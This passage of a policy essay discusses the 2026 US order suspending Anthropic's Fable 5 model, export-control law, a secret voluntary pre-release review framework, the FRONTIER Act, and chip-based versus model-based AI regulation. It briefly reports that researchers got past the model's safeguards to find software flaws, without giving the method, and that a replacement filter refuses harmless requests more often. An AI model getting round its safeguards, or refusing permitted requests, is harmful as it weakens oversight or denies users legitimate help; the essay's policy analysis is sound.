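The order followed a report from Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the method made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that several weaker models, some of them its own, could find them too. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made a similar point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but others can test it, whereas the government didn't publish its evidence.

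Commerce first let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on 30 June. Both models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often.

The "is informed" letter, a legal tool that came from chip controls, tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, with no public rulemaking. It is fairly easy to establish what is being exported and where when the product is a chip, which has a classification number, a known speed and a destination. This is harder when someone uses a model over the internet, because the weights stay on the developer's servers and the user receives only text.

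Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving foreigners access to Fable counts as an export. Access within the United States counts only if there is a "release" of the technology, and BIS said in 2016 that potential access isn't enough. The cloud computing gap in export rules, which let Chinese companies rent H100s, also weakens Commerce's case. Commerce's letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in certain countries, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

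Rozenshtein finds the legal basis partly plausible. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed for cyberattack tools. But the letter covered the models themselves rather than any kind of answer, and Rozenshtein agrees it is far from clear that remote use is an export. The House's vote for the Remote Access Security Act suggests that many members doubted it too.

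### The voluntary framework

Ten days before the executive order, President Trump called for a voluntary system for reviewing new models before release. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. Just Security notes that the President couldn't lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute authorizing it.

Officials finished the framework in early August but shared it only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework provides for a 30-day review and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either. By contrast, anyone can look up the performance limits for chips in 3A090.

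The framework excludes open models. That may avoid a difficult court case, but a review before release matters most for those models, because nobody can withdraw them later.

Events in June gave reason to doubt the word "voluntary". Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group at the government's request, and it released the model broadly only after the administration agreed. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that companies now know what may happen if they refuse. His October follow-up, *The Many Open Questions* (2026), lists some of the questions that the secrecy leaves unanswered, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. Adam Thierer, who has also criticised licences for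 compute, complained to Semafor about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

The FRONTIER Act would replace this with a written procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could bring ten years in prison.

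The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June order, because a method for finding minor software flaws probably doesn't threaten 50 lives or $1 billion of property, and Commerce could have cited another national security ground. Congress would have to close that gap to prevent a similar order.

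### Models first, chips first, or chips to enforce model rules

People who put **models first** think the law should address what a model can do and how well its developer controls it. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors take this approach, as did California and New York. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review. Sara Hooker's criticism of compute thresholds also supports testing models rather than counting operations. This position is strongest when developers are few, well known and mostly honest.

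Regulating chips first appeals to two groups that agree on little else. MIRI would rely on chip counts and inspections to verify the halt it wants. Supporters of the Chip Security and AI OVERWATCH acts want to keep American computing power from China, which they can do without deciding which models are dangerous. Many of them would oppose a domestic register.

The third position is to **use chips to enforce rules on models**. Egan and Heim's proposal that cloud providers check their customers fits this approach, as does Heim and Koessler's use of compute as a first filter. SB 1047 and the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill were stronger versions, combining duties on hardware with duties on models. This approach works best for companies that officials don't yet know about, because officials can find such a company through its chips and then apply the model rules to it. But it requires two sets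 of legal powers and staff who understand both chips and models.

Chip records would fit into existing model laws. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions each year, and must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Records from cloud providers and chip sellers would be an obvious way to verify this. The FRONTIER Act's register covers large developers' owners, offices and contacts, but not their chips. The Act's emergency orders could arguably bind a cloud provider that knew about an order and kept renting chips for the forbidden work. Congress could make this explicit, and could extend the register to every company with more than a set number of chips, whatever its revenue.
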